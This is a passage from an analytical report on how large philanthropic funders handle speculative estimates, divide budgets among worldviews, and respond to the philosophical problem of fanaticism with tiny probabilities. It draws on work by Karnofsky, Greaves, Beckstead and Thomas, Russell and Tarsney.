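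Weights matter even where the evidence is good. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present's prize-winning essay on GiveWell's water programs combined a model based on direct evidence with one based on indirect evidence. According to *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), the estimated benefits could be about 50 percent lower or 40 percent higher than GiveWell's previous figure, depending on the weights. For one program, the essay gave the indirect model three quarters of the weight, and the estimate came out about 20 percent lower. Speculative grants have much less evidence to guide the choice of weights.

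This freedom makes it easier to defend a conclusion one already likes. Helen Toner noted in the comments that a cluster thinker who loses one argument and moves on to another looks much like someone rationalizing. Beckstead worried about this in his own thinking, because a person with ten arguments can easily dismiss the failure of any one. He suggested reviewing the others whenever one fails. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes rationalization for sound judgment, and vice versa. He thought sequence thinkers can rationalize too, but that they at least show their assumptions.

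Some readers doubt that sequence thinking and cluster thinking are distinct styles, since a single model can include expert opinion and track records. Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking was the Copenhagen Consensus, which ranks ways of helping the world by their ratio of benefits to costs. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that a panel of economists makes the final ranking and often departs from those ratios, which looks like cluster thinking. Karnofsky answered that pure examples are rare and that the ratios still seemed central. The distinction is clearest when one estimate is far larger than the rest, because only a sequence thinker will let that estimate decide the matter.

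### Real differences that a cap can hide

The largest estimate is sometimes right. Robert Wiblin, another commenter, imagined a funder who believes the solar system is all there is and gives a space charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact, but prefers a rival charity. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, so the universe is 10<sup>22</sup> times larger than the funder thought. The space charity's score stays at 5 out of 5, and the funder still prefers the rival. Karnofsky didn't think the funder was necessarily wrong to do so.

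Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 projects each claim to do 100,000 units of good, and only one claim is true. A funder who caps each estimate at 10 and instead chooses safe projects worth 20 each will make the better choice 99 times out of 100. Yet the safe projects will do 2,000 units of good in total, while the risky ones would have done 100,000. If only 1 in 10,000 such claims is true, the risky projects have an expected total of 1,000, and the cap leads to the right choice. Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking improves the typical result at the expense of the average, and cited the drunk as someone whose extreme reasoning is simply wrong.

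He acknowledged that he had been too skeptical. He had at first resisted the arguments for helping poor countries rather than rich ones, allowing more people to migrate for work, and taking certain global catastrophic risks seriously. He later regarded all three as extremely important and concluded that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realized.

Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking because it produces unconventional ideas, exposes assumptions to criticism, and helps people notice when one problem is vastly larger than another. He recommends using sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to make the final choice. A promising but fragile argument can then justify research that would make it more robust, even if it can't yet justify a large grant. He also thinks a funder with substantial resources could support such research for several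 causes at once, even when the assumptions that favor one contradict those that favor another.

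## Dividing a budget among worldviews

By 2016, Karnofsky was applying this idea to whole budgets as well as research. *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty, and these are often hard to tell apart. Open Philanthropy found several worldviews plausible, so it put substantial money behind each.

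Karnofsky's main example compared malaria nets with campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. GiveWell estimated at the time that nets could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25 percent better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as nets. Someone who values a person's year 100 times as much should still think them 100 times as good. The two causes are equally good only if a person's year is worth about 10,000 hen years, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right ratio would be so close to that.

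Maximizing expected value seems to favor choosing one worldview and spending everything on it. Investors diversify because they can go bankrupt, but if all of a foundation's projects fail, the worst outcome is that it has done no good, and Karnofsky thought a funder should accept that risk. He also conceded that if one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1 percent chance that it is right would be enough to favor it.

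### The 2016 case for spreading money

Karnofsky's case for diversifying applied only if the funder found several worldviews highly plausible and money had strongly diminishing returns within each. He guessed that once spending on a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk passed tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

Suppose a budget split equally among ten worldviews produces 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Giving the best worldview the whole budget would multiply its money by ten but, by Karnofsky's guess, only double its good to 10 units. If that relationship holds at every scale, the ideal split gives the best worldview 53 percent of the money and each of the others about 5 percent, for a total of 15.7 units.

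Equal shares beat concentration in this example only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He thought the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark", and he attributed this to something like cluster thinking, which limits the weight given to an uncertain argument. That limit does more than diminishing returns to prevent the whole budget from going to a worldview with astronomical stakes.

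Karnofsky had a separate argument for cases where people's values differ too much to compare. In it, people negotiate before knowing how much money each will have, behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the rest will put some of it into the others' favorite causes. Under his guess about returns, a rich person who gives away nine tenths of a fortune does half as much good by their own standards, but would gain far more if somebody else turned out to be the rich one. This argument also depends on diminishing returns. Without them, a 1 in 10 chance of controlling all the money would be worth as much on average as a certain tenth of it, and nobody would gain from the agreement.

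The remaining reasons were practical. Hiring staff and building up a field take years, so a funder that expects to change its mind benefits from having started in several causes, an advantage known as option value. Working in several causes also lets a funder advise donors who hold different worldviews and learn more about its own judgment. If it backs ten independent causes that each have a 10 percent chance of a major success, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one. Karnofsky didn't recommend any of this to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

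### Buckets and fairness agreements

The 2016 essay didn't say how large each share should be. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing the money into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants and for deciding whether to spend now or save. The main buckets were for three worldviews. The "long-termist" worldview judges grants by how much they improve civilization's long-term prospects. The other two judge them by nearer-term effects; one counts only humans, and the other gives most relevant animals at least 1 percent of a human's weight.

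The update explained why averaging over moral views may not give a common measure. Suppose a funder thinks a chicken counts for either a hundredth or a millionth of a human, with equal probability. Measured in humans, a chicken is worth about 0.005 on average, so one human is worth about 200 chickens. Measured in chickens, a human is worth either 100 or 1 million, which averages about 500,000. The funder's beliefs are the same, but changing the unit before averaging changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2,500. This is a version of the two envelopes problem. Karnofsky found it more natural to measure in humans but knew of no clear principle for choosing.

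Another objection was that some people favor human causes because they distrust rough numerical estimates of moral weight, so using such an estimate to settle the matter assumes that they are wrong.

Open Philanthropy also found it intuitive that a funder should take an extraordinary opportunity in one worldview when that means giving up only an ordinary one in another. In its example, cage-free campaigns do as much good per dollar as 5 years of healthy human life, while the usual human charities provide 0.002 years per dollar. A newly found treatment for a rare disease would provide 2 million years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than the usual human charity but less than half as good as the campaigns, so a funder using one common measure would reject it. A funder with a separate budget for human charities would take it.

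To set the size of each bucket, staff would consider how likely they were to endorse that worldview after long reflection and how much was at stake. If they give one worldview 80 percent credence and another 20 percent, but the second offers opportunities 1,000 times as good if it is right, there is a case for giving the second more than a fifth of the budget. Open Philanthropy expected to compromise between dividing the money by credence alone and dividing it by expected value.

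It also wanted to honor "fairness agreements," deals that the worldviews might have made with each other. Suppose two worldviews have $50 million each, and this century is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A dollar for the long-termist worldview does 3 units of good in a dangerous century and 1 in a safe one. If each worldview keeps its own money, the long-termist one does an expected 100 million units of good. Suppose they instead agree, before learning which kind of century it is, that the long-termist worldview will get $75 million if it is dangerous and $15 million if it is safe, with the rest going to the other worldview. The long-termist worldview's expected good rises to 120 million units, and the other's average budget rises from $50 million to $55 million.

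No actual fairness agreement exists, so somebody has to imagine what the parties would have agreed to before they knew the facts, and then carry it out. Open Philanthropy thought that if its views on AI were correct, this was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, so a fairness agreement would favor long-termist work. But the people imagining the agreement already know which side it will help, and Open Philanthropy did not settle on a method for working out the terms in its update.

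Long-termist work would probably get at least half of all the money, and about 10 percent would probably go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on exotic or speculative claims. Karnofsky said he would find it easier to trust a funder's motives if it made a real sacrifice for straightforward charity. Other board members generally didn't share that reasoning but agreed that the allocation was important, and he thought they would probably agree that self-deception would be a greater worry without it. Half of the 10 percent was to be a fixed share of each year's giving, and the other half could be spent whenever it would do the most good. This led to a $75 million allocation to GiveWell's top charities for 2017. The funders of Good Ventures had the final say on all the buckets.

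### Four worldviews without a shared scale

Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews. The first, global health and wellbeing, emphasizes measurable gains, often for very poor people. The second, global catastrophic risk, emphasizes preventing rare disasters. The third focuses on scientific and technological progress, and the fourth includes concern for animals.

The page still mentions diminishing returns, but its main argument for dividing the budget is now that there is no common scale for comparing impact across worldviews. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. The current page doesn't use the veil of ignorance or fairness agreements, and it gives no precise formula for the shares.

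The lack of a common unit justifies some of these divisions better than others. People who disagree about whether a hen's suffering matters may have no common unit. But someone who favors scientific progress and someone who favors health programs could both want people to live longer and better lives, and disagree only about how to achieve that. They have a common unit, and Coefficient Giving already uses its funding bar to compare some research grants with health programs. To justify dividing a budget between science and health, the funder has to rely on diminishing returns or on doubts about its estimates.

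### What diminishing returns can't prevent

Suppose a funder does put two worldviews on one scale. It gives one of them credence p, and the stakes in that worldview are s times as large as in the other. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a worldview's money adds the same amount of good. If x is the share of the budget that goes to the first worldview, the funder should maximize

p × s × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

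The best share is x = ps ÷ (ps + 1 − p). With 10 percent credence (p = 0.1) and stakes 1,000 times as large (s = 1,000), that is 100 ÷ 100.9, or about 99 percent. The table gives the best share for other cases.

| Credence | Equal stakes | Stakes 10 times as large | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% | 99% |

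The first column is also what each worldview would get if the funder ignored stakes and divided the money by credence.

Other assumptions about returns have little effect on this result. Under Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good, returns diminish more slowly, and the share rises from 99 percent to 99.9 percent. If returns diminish much faster, so that doubling the money cuts the value of the last dollar to a quarter instead of a half, the share is still 91 percent. A cause that can't absorb any more money would leave some for the others, but a larger claim about its stakes would still get it funded first.

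Even with diminishing returns, a worldview can get nearly the whole budget if its stakes are claimed to be high enough. To prevent that, a funder has to refuse to multiply credence by stakes, which it can justify if the worldviews' values are incomparable. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the argument from diminishing returns is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger, but it doesn't think it is in that situation, because the values have no common scale.

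### Setting the shares

Most philosophical work on this question concerns moral theories rather than worldviews, but the problem is similar. The most popular rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness: score each option under every theory, weight the scores by credence and choose the option with the highest total. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point out that donors who follow this rule will rarely split a donation. In their example, a donor has 60 percent credence in a theory on which deworming is five times as valuable as soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory on which the reverse is true. A dollar for deworming scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens scores 2.6, so the donor gives the whole budget to deworming.

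Many people would instead split the money 60 to 40. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a way to justify this, in which each theory has an imaginary agent who gets a share of the donor's resources in proportion to the donor's credence in that theory and can bargain with the other agents. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar division between global health and the long-term future. Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each agent can spend its share as it likes, and agents trade only if both sides gain.

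A trade between worldviews can do more good by both their standards than fixed budgets. Suppose a grantmaker assigns $50 million each to a health worldview and a catastrophic-risk worldview. Each worldview has a favorite project that does 1 unit of good per $1 million by its own standard and none by the other's. A disease surveillance network does 0.7 units per $1 million by both standards. With fixed budgets, each worldview's money goes to its favorite project, which does more good per dollar by its standard than the network, and produces 50 units. Spending the combined $100 million on the network would produce 70 units by each standard.

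If the health worldview has $80 million and the other has $20 million, pooling everything would be a bad trade for health, which would get 70 units instead of 80. But if health contributed only $20 million to match the other side, it would get 60 units from its favorite project and 28 from the network, for a total of 88. The smaller worldview would get 28 instead of 20. This trade doesn't require knowing how one worldview's units compare with the other's.

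In the most extreme case that Kaczmarek and colleagues consider, more births are good under one theory and bad under the other. If a donor gives half the money to a fertility program and half to contraception, the two grants cancel out. Malaria nets do some good under both theories, so giving all the money to nets is better than the split under either one.

When several trades would benefit both sides, the agents need a way to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, it selects the option that maximizes

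(u₁ − d₁)<sup>p</sup> × (u₂ − d₂)<sup>1 − p</sup>

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values under each theory, d₁ and d₂ are the values if there is no agreement, and p is the credence in the first theory. If each theory assigns value only to its own project, returns are constant, and having no agreement is the worst outcome under both theories, a theory with credence p gets a share p of the money. Multiplying all of one theory's values by 1,000 multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. A theory's share therefore doesn't grow when its stakes are exaggerated or when they really are higher.

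Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found several problems with this approach:

- The result depends on what would happen without an agreement, and with imaginary agents there may be no fact about that. It could be the worst outcome for everyone, doing nothing, or letting one theory chosen at random decide. In the Moral Marketplace Theory, each agent spends its own share.
- Under their version, giving the whole budget to one cause by a weighted coin flip is as good as splitting it. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to flip a coin.
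- The answer also depends on which decisions the agents negotiate together. If one theory cares mostly about one decision and the second mostly about another, each can give way on what matters less to it, but only if both decisions are part of the same negotiation. A foundation that sets budgets one program at a time could miss such trades.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft, but they call the question open in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

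An older idea is a moral parliament, in which each theory is assigned delegates in proportion to credence in it, and the delegates vote on what to do. If a simple majority decides, the delegates for a theory with 51 percent of the seats can control the whole budget, so delegates for minority views depend on trading votes or on special rules. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the proposal underdeveloped.

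The simplest method is to give each worldview an equal share, but the result depends on how the funder counts worldviews. With Coefficient Giving's current four, catastrophic risk would get a quarter of the money. If the organization listed AI and pandemics as separate worldviews, they would get two fifths between them, even though the causes themselves hadn't changed. Dividing by credence avoids this, because AI and pandemics would split the credence originally assigned to catastrophic risk. But somebody still has to choose the credences, and no later result will show whether 30 percent was right for a moral view.

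### The dispute over animal welfare

Ariel Simnegar, who had no affiliation with Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that it should move most of its near-term funding to animal welfare over several years. Animal welfare had been getting an average of about 17 percent of that funding. Simnegar relied on research by Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy had paid $315,500 in 2021 to study how much different animals' welfare counts. Together with an analysis of past campaigns, that research implied that cage-free work was on average about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if new campaigns were only a tenth as cost-effective as the average, they would still be about 100 times as cost-effective as those charities.

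Simnegar argued that rejecting the figure of 1,000 requires an extreme view. One could hold that pleasure and pain make up only 0.1 percent of what matters in a human life, that a unit of human welfare counts 1,000 times as much as the same unit in an animal, or a combination of the two, such as 1 percent and a factor of 10. Simnegar found all of these views hard to defend.

Simnegar also expected Open Philanthropy to reply that diversification rules out giving most of the money to a controversial cause. But Open Philanthropy had given AI most of its long-termist funding in 2017, 2019 and 2021, even though thoughtful people also disagree about AI risk, so controversy alone isn't a sufficient objection. The comparison is otherwise weak, because AI and pandemics compete within one worldview and are judged by one standard, while the dispute over hens is partly about which standard to use.

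Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking, replied that the organization had separate bars for human and animal grants and hadn't focused on comparing them. It estimated that the gap in cost-effectiveness between the next animal grant and the next human grant was within a factor of 10, which she considered well within the margin of error. She gave several reasons for the difference. The organization used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities and assumed a narrower range between an animal's best and worst experiences. It also thought new animal grants were about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis of past campaigns, because it had already funded many of the best ones. The 2016 figure of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation based on early successes.

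Her reply weakens the case for a thousandfold gap, but it doesn't by itself justify the existing split, because she didn't say which side was ahead. Suppose returns are logarithmic and animals get 17 percent of the money. If the next dollar for animals does ten times as much good as the next dollar for people, the best share for animals is 67 percent. If it does a tenth as much, the best share is 2 percent. An estimate this uncertain is compatible with almost any budget, so the 17 percent share needs another justification, such as the view that the two bars shouldn't be compared at all. Oehlsen said Open Philanthropy hadn't decided whether to try to make the two bars equal. If it became confident that it should, and the gap was large, she expected the allocation to change, with plenty of notice for staff.

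Simnegar pointed out that in 2016 Karnofsky had thought it unlikely that the figures for hens and humans would be so close. Oehlsen was wary of publishing exact figures because she didn't want people to rely on them too much, so outsiders couldn't check how the gap had shrunk.

In the discussion that followed Oehlsen's reply, Carl Shulman objected to the research itself, using the two envelopes problem. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an animal's importance grows with the number of brain computations affected by pleasure or pain, which would make an elephant millions of times as important as a fruit fly. If the fly's value is fixed at 1, that chance alone makes the elephant worth tens of thousands of flies on average. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1, the same chance reduces the fly's average value by only about 1 percent. Shulman thought Rethink Priorities had in effect fixed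 the human's value, which largely determined its conclusion in advance. He still favored animal welfare over Open Philanthropy's other near-term work at the margin, because so few other funders support it.

The Rethink Priorities team replied that it had considered the problem and still thought its approach was worth developing, though it was willing to reconsider. More neurons might allow more intense pain, but they might also reduce an animal's need for pain, since an intelligent animal has other ways to avoid danger. The team also wanted a method that no unlikely theory could dominate just because it implied the largest difference between species. Open Philanthropy has a similar reason for keeping separate buckets, although the team's results would favor moving money out of the human bucket.

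### Whether GiveWell's grants need another reason

People within Coefficient Giving also disagree about diversification. In December 2025, when it announced its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and his colleague Otis Reid disagreed about why it should give the money. Both accepted the comparison of funding bars. Coefficient Giving reported that Berger saw some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants, even if they weren't quite as cost-effective, because they add a "modicum of worldview diversification" to a riskier portfolio. Reid thought the estimates of return already captured these benefits. Neither had changed his mind by July 2026, when Coefficient Giving greatly increased the commitment.

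The argument from incomparable values does little to support Berger here, because GiveWell's grants and Coefficient Giving's own global health grants both aim mainly to give people longer lives and higher incomes, and Coefficient Giving converts these benefits into the same units. Reid's position implies that if the conversion already includes the right discount for speculative estimates, counting safety again would correct for the same problem twice.

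Berger's view makes more sense if the discount itself may be wrong. The conversion rate between the two organizations' estimates changed by 44 percent between 2023 and 2025, and a funder might want part of its budget to depend less on such judgments. An estimate of lives saved per dollar also leaves out the 2018 reasons for straightforward charity, such as guarding against self-deception. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving linked Berger's argument to that earlier idea and expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10 percent of its 2026 giving, close to the 2018 target. The disagreement hardly affects the budget while the two bars are about equal, but it would matter if GiveWell's grants fell clearly below Coefficient Giving's bar. Berger hasn't said how large a shortfall he would accept.

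## Whether these practices answer the problem of fanaticism

Most of the practices described so far correct estimates that are probably too high. Fanaticism would be a problem even if every estimate were right, because a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however tiny. Some philosophers argue that a funder can't avoid fanaticism just by giving up expected value maximization.

### The stepwise argument

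Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of working by 0.1 percent of its current value. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket promises 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and the person dies that night.

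The argument also applies to grants. Suppose the first grant is certain to save one life, and each later grant saves ten times as many lives as the one before but is 1 percent less likely to succeed. After ten trades, the grant has a 90 percent chance of saving 10 billion lives. After 1,000 trades, it has a 0.99<sup>1,000</sup> chance, or about 0.004 percent, of saving 10<sup>1,000</sup> lives. If each grant is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Further trades can bring the chance of success as close to zero as one likes.

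Most people would want to stop early. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that the dying person could have had a more than 99 percent chance of living ten billion years. But stopping there means rejecting the next trade, which is as favorable as the ones before it.

Nothing in this argument mentions expected value. It assumes only that a large enough gain can make up for a very small loss of probability, and that "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A funder therefore has to choose among these positions:

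- Accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Hold that at some point no gain, however large, can justify a tiny increase in the risk of failure. They call this timidity.
- Give up transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about the last option, though others have defended it. Its practical drawback is that a funder who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the original grant and less money.

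Timidity has consequences that are harder to accept than refusing one deal with the devil, even though it looks like the natural choice for a cautious funder. Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, concedes that a critic might consider timidity a minor drawback of rejecting fanaticism.

Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify it so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1 percent chance, if it switches on, of a fault that reduces the number to 999. That seems an obvious improvement. A second modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the faulty case to 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine usually saves 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives when it switches on, but saves nobody if the fault occurs. The chance that it saves anyone has fallen from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Someone who thinks this drop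 outweighs any gain has to reject at least one of the modifications, even though each one saves only one fewer life if the fault occurs and ten times as many lives if it doesn't, which is 99 times as likely.

Timidity can also make the value of a grant depend on distant events that the grant can't affect, so a funder who accepted a timid theory might need to know about those events before choosing between grants. Suppose a faraway galaxy may or may not contain a vast, flourishing population. One project has a tiny chance of creating an equally large population here, but only if the galaxy is empty. Another would create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but only if the galaxy is full. Beckstead and Thomas show that in some such cases, a timid theory doesn't rank the second project higher, because the second project adds lives only to a universe that is already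 going well.

### Russell's objections

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it should remain better when the same unaffected events are added to both. Funders use this principle whenever they compare two grants without first working out what is happening in the rest of the universe. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that the general form of separability leads to a contradiction.

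In game W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If heads first appears on flip n, the game creates 2<sup>n</sup> happy lives. Game X has the same probabilities but always creates one life fewer, so it has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, and so on. X is clearly worse than W. Game Y has the same probabilities as X, so it is also worse than W. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

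Russell then links the games with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they switch roles. Each game still has the right probabilities. For example, X creates one life whenever the extra coin lands heads, which is half the time. But however the coins land, X and Y together create exactly twice as many lives as W:

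| First heads in W | Lives from W | Lives from X and Y (either way round) | Total for X and Y | Total for two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Flip 2 | 4 | 1 and 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Flip 3 | 8 | 1 and 15 | 16 | 16 |

Together, the two worse games always have the same result as the two better ones, so the worse games can't be worse as a pair. Either separability is false in general, or something besides the number of happy lives matters.

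Wilkinson's favorite argument has a similar weakness. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism but doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that this uncertainty can require them to prefer a long shot today to a sure good. Yet the same person would no longer rank the long shot higher if archaeologists settled the question, whatever the answer. It seems absurd to make a choice while knowing that learning the answer would overturn it.

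Russell replies that fanatics face the same absurdity. A fanatic can construct a game like W that is worth more than any prize it could give, because there is always a larger possible prize. Suppose the fanatic chooses between two such games, the second with slightly better prizes. The second is better before anyone plays. But once it has been played, the fanatic would rather have the unplayed first game than the prize, however large the prize is. The principle that Wilkinson uses against opponents of fanaticism therefore also counts against fanaticism.

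Restricting the principles can repair both arguments, for example by applying separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted version supports fanaticism. But Russell finds the restriction hard to justify, since the intuition that distant galaxies are irrelevant has nothing to do with how many outcomes a gamble has. Russell doesn't choose a side and considers every consistent view strange. This gives funders somewhat less reason to accept fanaticism, but it doesn't make the machine example any easier to explain.

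### Putting a limit on value

One way to be timid is to hold that there is a limit to how much good an outcome can contain, or to how much a good outcome should count in decisions. Suppose a funder values saving n lives at

n ÷ (1 + n/1,000,000,000)

When n is small, this is almost exactly n. Saving a billion lives counts as half a billion, and no number of lives counts as more than a billion. A chance below 1 in a billion can therefore never outweigh one life saved for certain, so a grantmaker who valued lives this way would refuse Pascal's mugger.

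The same formula makes the funder timid when many lives are at stake. Saving 100 billion lives for certain is worth about 990.1 million, while a 99 percent chance of saving any larger number is worth at most 990 million. The funder would therefore refuse a 1 percent risk of saving no one, even for a chance to save a billion times as many people. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that value levels off in this way, especially for harms. A year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many people have already suffered.

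A limit on value doesn't always make a funder less interested in small probabilities, either. Suppose the formula applies to the total number of good lives in the world's history. That total will be 100 billion if humanity dies out soon, which has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a trillion otherwise. A funder can save 1,000 lives for certain or slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Without a limit on value, reducing the risk is better if it falls by more than about 1 in 900 million. With the limit, a reduction of 1 in 4.5 billion is enough, because the limit lowers the value of adding 1,000 lives to a future with a trillion lives even more than it lowers the value of that future. A foundation that adopted bounded value to spend less on extinction risks could therefore spend more on them.

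Ordinary risk aversion doesn't remove fanaticism unless it is extreme enough to put an upper limit on how much any payoff can count. A funder might, for example, maximize the square root of the number of lives saved. This greatly favors safe grants, but square roots still grow without limit, so a large enough payoff will always outweigh a safe grant, however unlikely that payoff is.

### Ignoring small probabilities

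Another proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. One of Monton's arguments, which Wilkinson discusses, is that maximizing expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, but people live only once, and not long enough for the most extreme gambles to pay off.

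A large foundation is in a better position than an individual because it can make many grants. If it makes 1,000 independent grants that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This is a good reason for hits-based giving. But if each grant has a 1 in a trillion chance, the chance of at least one success is only about 1 in a billion. Wilkinson replies that morality is concerned with how the whole world goes, which depends on countless decisions by different people, but this helps only if enough of them take similar gambles.

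The simplest version of the proposal fails because its results depend on how the funder divides up the possibilities. Suppose a funder ignores chances below 1 in a million. The research program in this report's opening example costs $10 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, so the funder would consider it. If the funder split the money into 100 equal grants, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, it would ignore them all. The same problem arises with outcomes, because a funder could divide a 50 percent chance of ten happy years into an enormous number of slightly different decades, each with a probability below the threshold.

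Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability. It avoids the second problem because it doesn't depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. But it is still timid, and it may have no effect on the grants that worry people. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and the research reduces this to 9.999 percent. The catastrophe and its absence are both fairly likely, so a funder who ignores only improbable outcomes will ignore neither, even though the grant changes the probability by only 0.001 percentage points.

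Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that a funder who also ignores small differences will have incoherent preferences. Suppose a funder always prefers saving one life for certain to avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of any loss, however large. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. The first trade saves one life in every future but causes 1,001 deaths in future 1. The funder accepts, because the loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second trade does the same but puts the loss in future 2, and so on. After the funder has accepted all 1,000 trades, every future has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001, so a net loss of one life is certain.

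Tarsney therefore argues that people can rationally take a range of attitudes toward extreme risks, but not complete fanaticism or a complete refusal to give weight to small differences in probability.

Even if discounting small probabilities is defensible, it may change less than its supporters hope. According to a *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen thinks such discounting protects people from Pascal's mugging but doesn't by itself defeat the case for prioritizing the distant future. The probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe this century may be well above any sensible threshold for discounting, even if the amount by which one donor can change that probability is below it.

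### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2018) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that even a much weaker rule than maximizing expected value can require a funder to accept many gambles. The rule, stochastic dominance, is about as weak as such rules get. It forbids choosing an option only if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Hardly anyone would choose an option the rule forbids.

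A gamble with a 50 percent chance of saving two lives and a 50 percent chance of causing one death doesn't, on its own, dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a loss. But the total value of the world also depends on things the gamble can't affect, and their value is uncertain. For any given level of total value, the gamble helps to reach it if the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It causes a failure if the rest of the world exceeds the level by less than one life and the gamble goes wrong. If the uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide and smooth enough, the first case is nearly twice as likely as the second at every level. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching every level, which means it dominates doing nothing.

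Tarsney argues that anyone who cares impartially about all lives faces enormous background uncertainty. The number of people who have ever lived is uncertain by billions, and it is even harder to say how well their lives went. Past animals and possible life elsewhere add much more uncertainty.

This applies to the choice between nets that save 2,000 lives and research that might avert a catastrophe. Suppose the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal curve, and its middle half spans a billion lives. The research can dominate the nets only if its chance of success is above about 1 in 360,000. At the 1 in 100,000 chance, the research does dominate if the catastrophe would kill a billion people, so a funder who accepts these numbers should choose it even if they reject expected value. At the pessimistic funder's chance of 1 in 100 million,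 no payoff would be large enough to make the research dominate.

The threshold depends heavily on the spread of the background uncertainty. If the middle half of the distribution spans a trillion lives, the threshold falls to about 1 in 360 million, and the pessimistic estimate also exceeds it. The argument also assumes that value adds up across all lives, which is false under some worldviews. But it gives funders a way to distinguish two kinds of long shot that they often treat alike. A funder who dislikes fanaticism may still have to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a global disaster, but can refuse Pascal's mugger.

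### What each practice does about fanaticism

Only some of the discounting practices change what a funder would do if it knew the true probabilities.

| Practice | Does it still maximize expected value? | Can a large enough payoff always win? |
|---|---|---|
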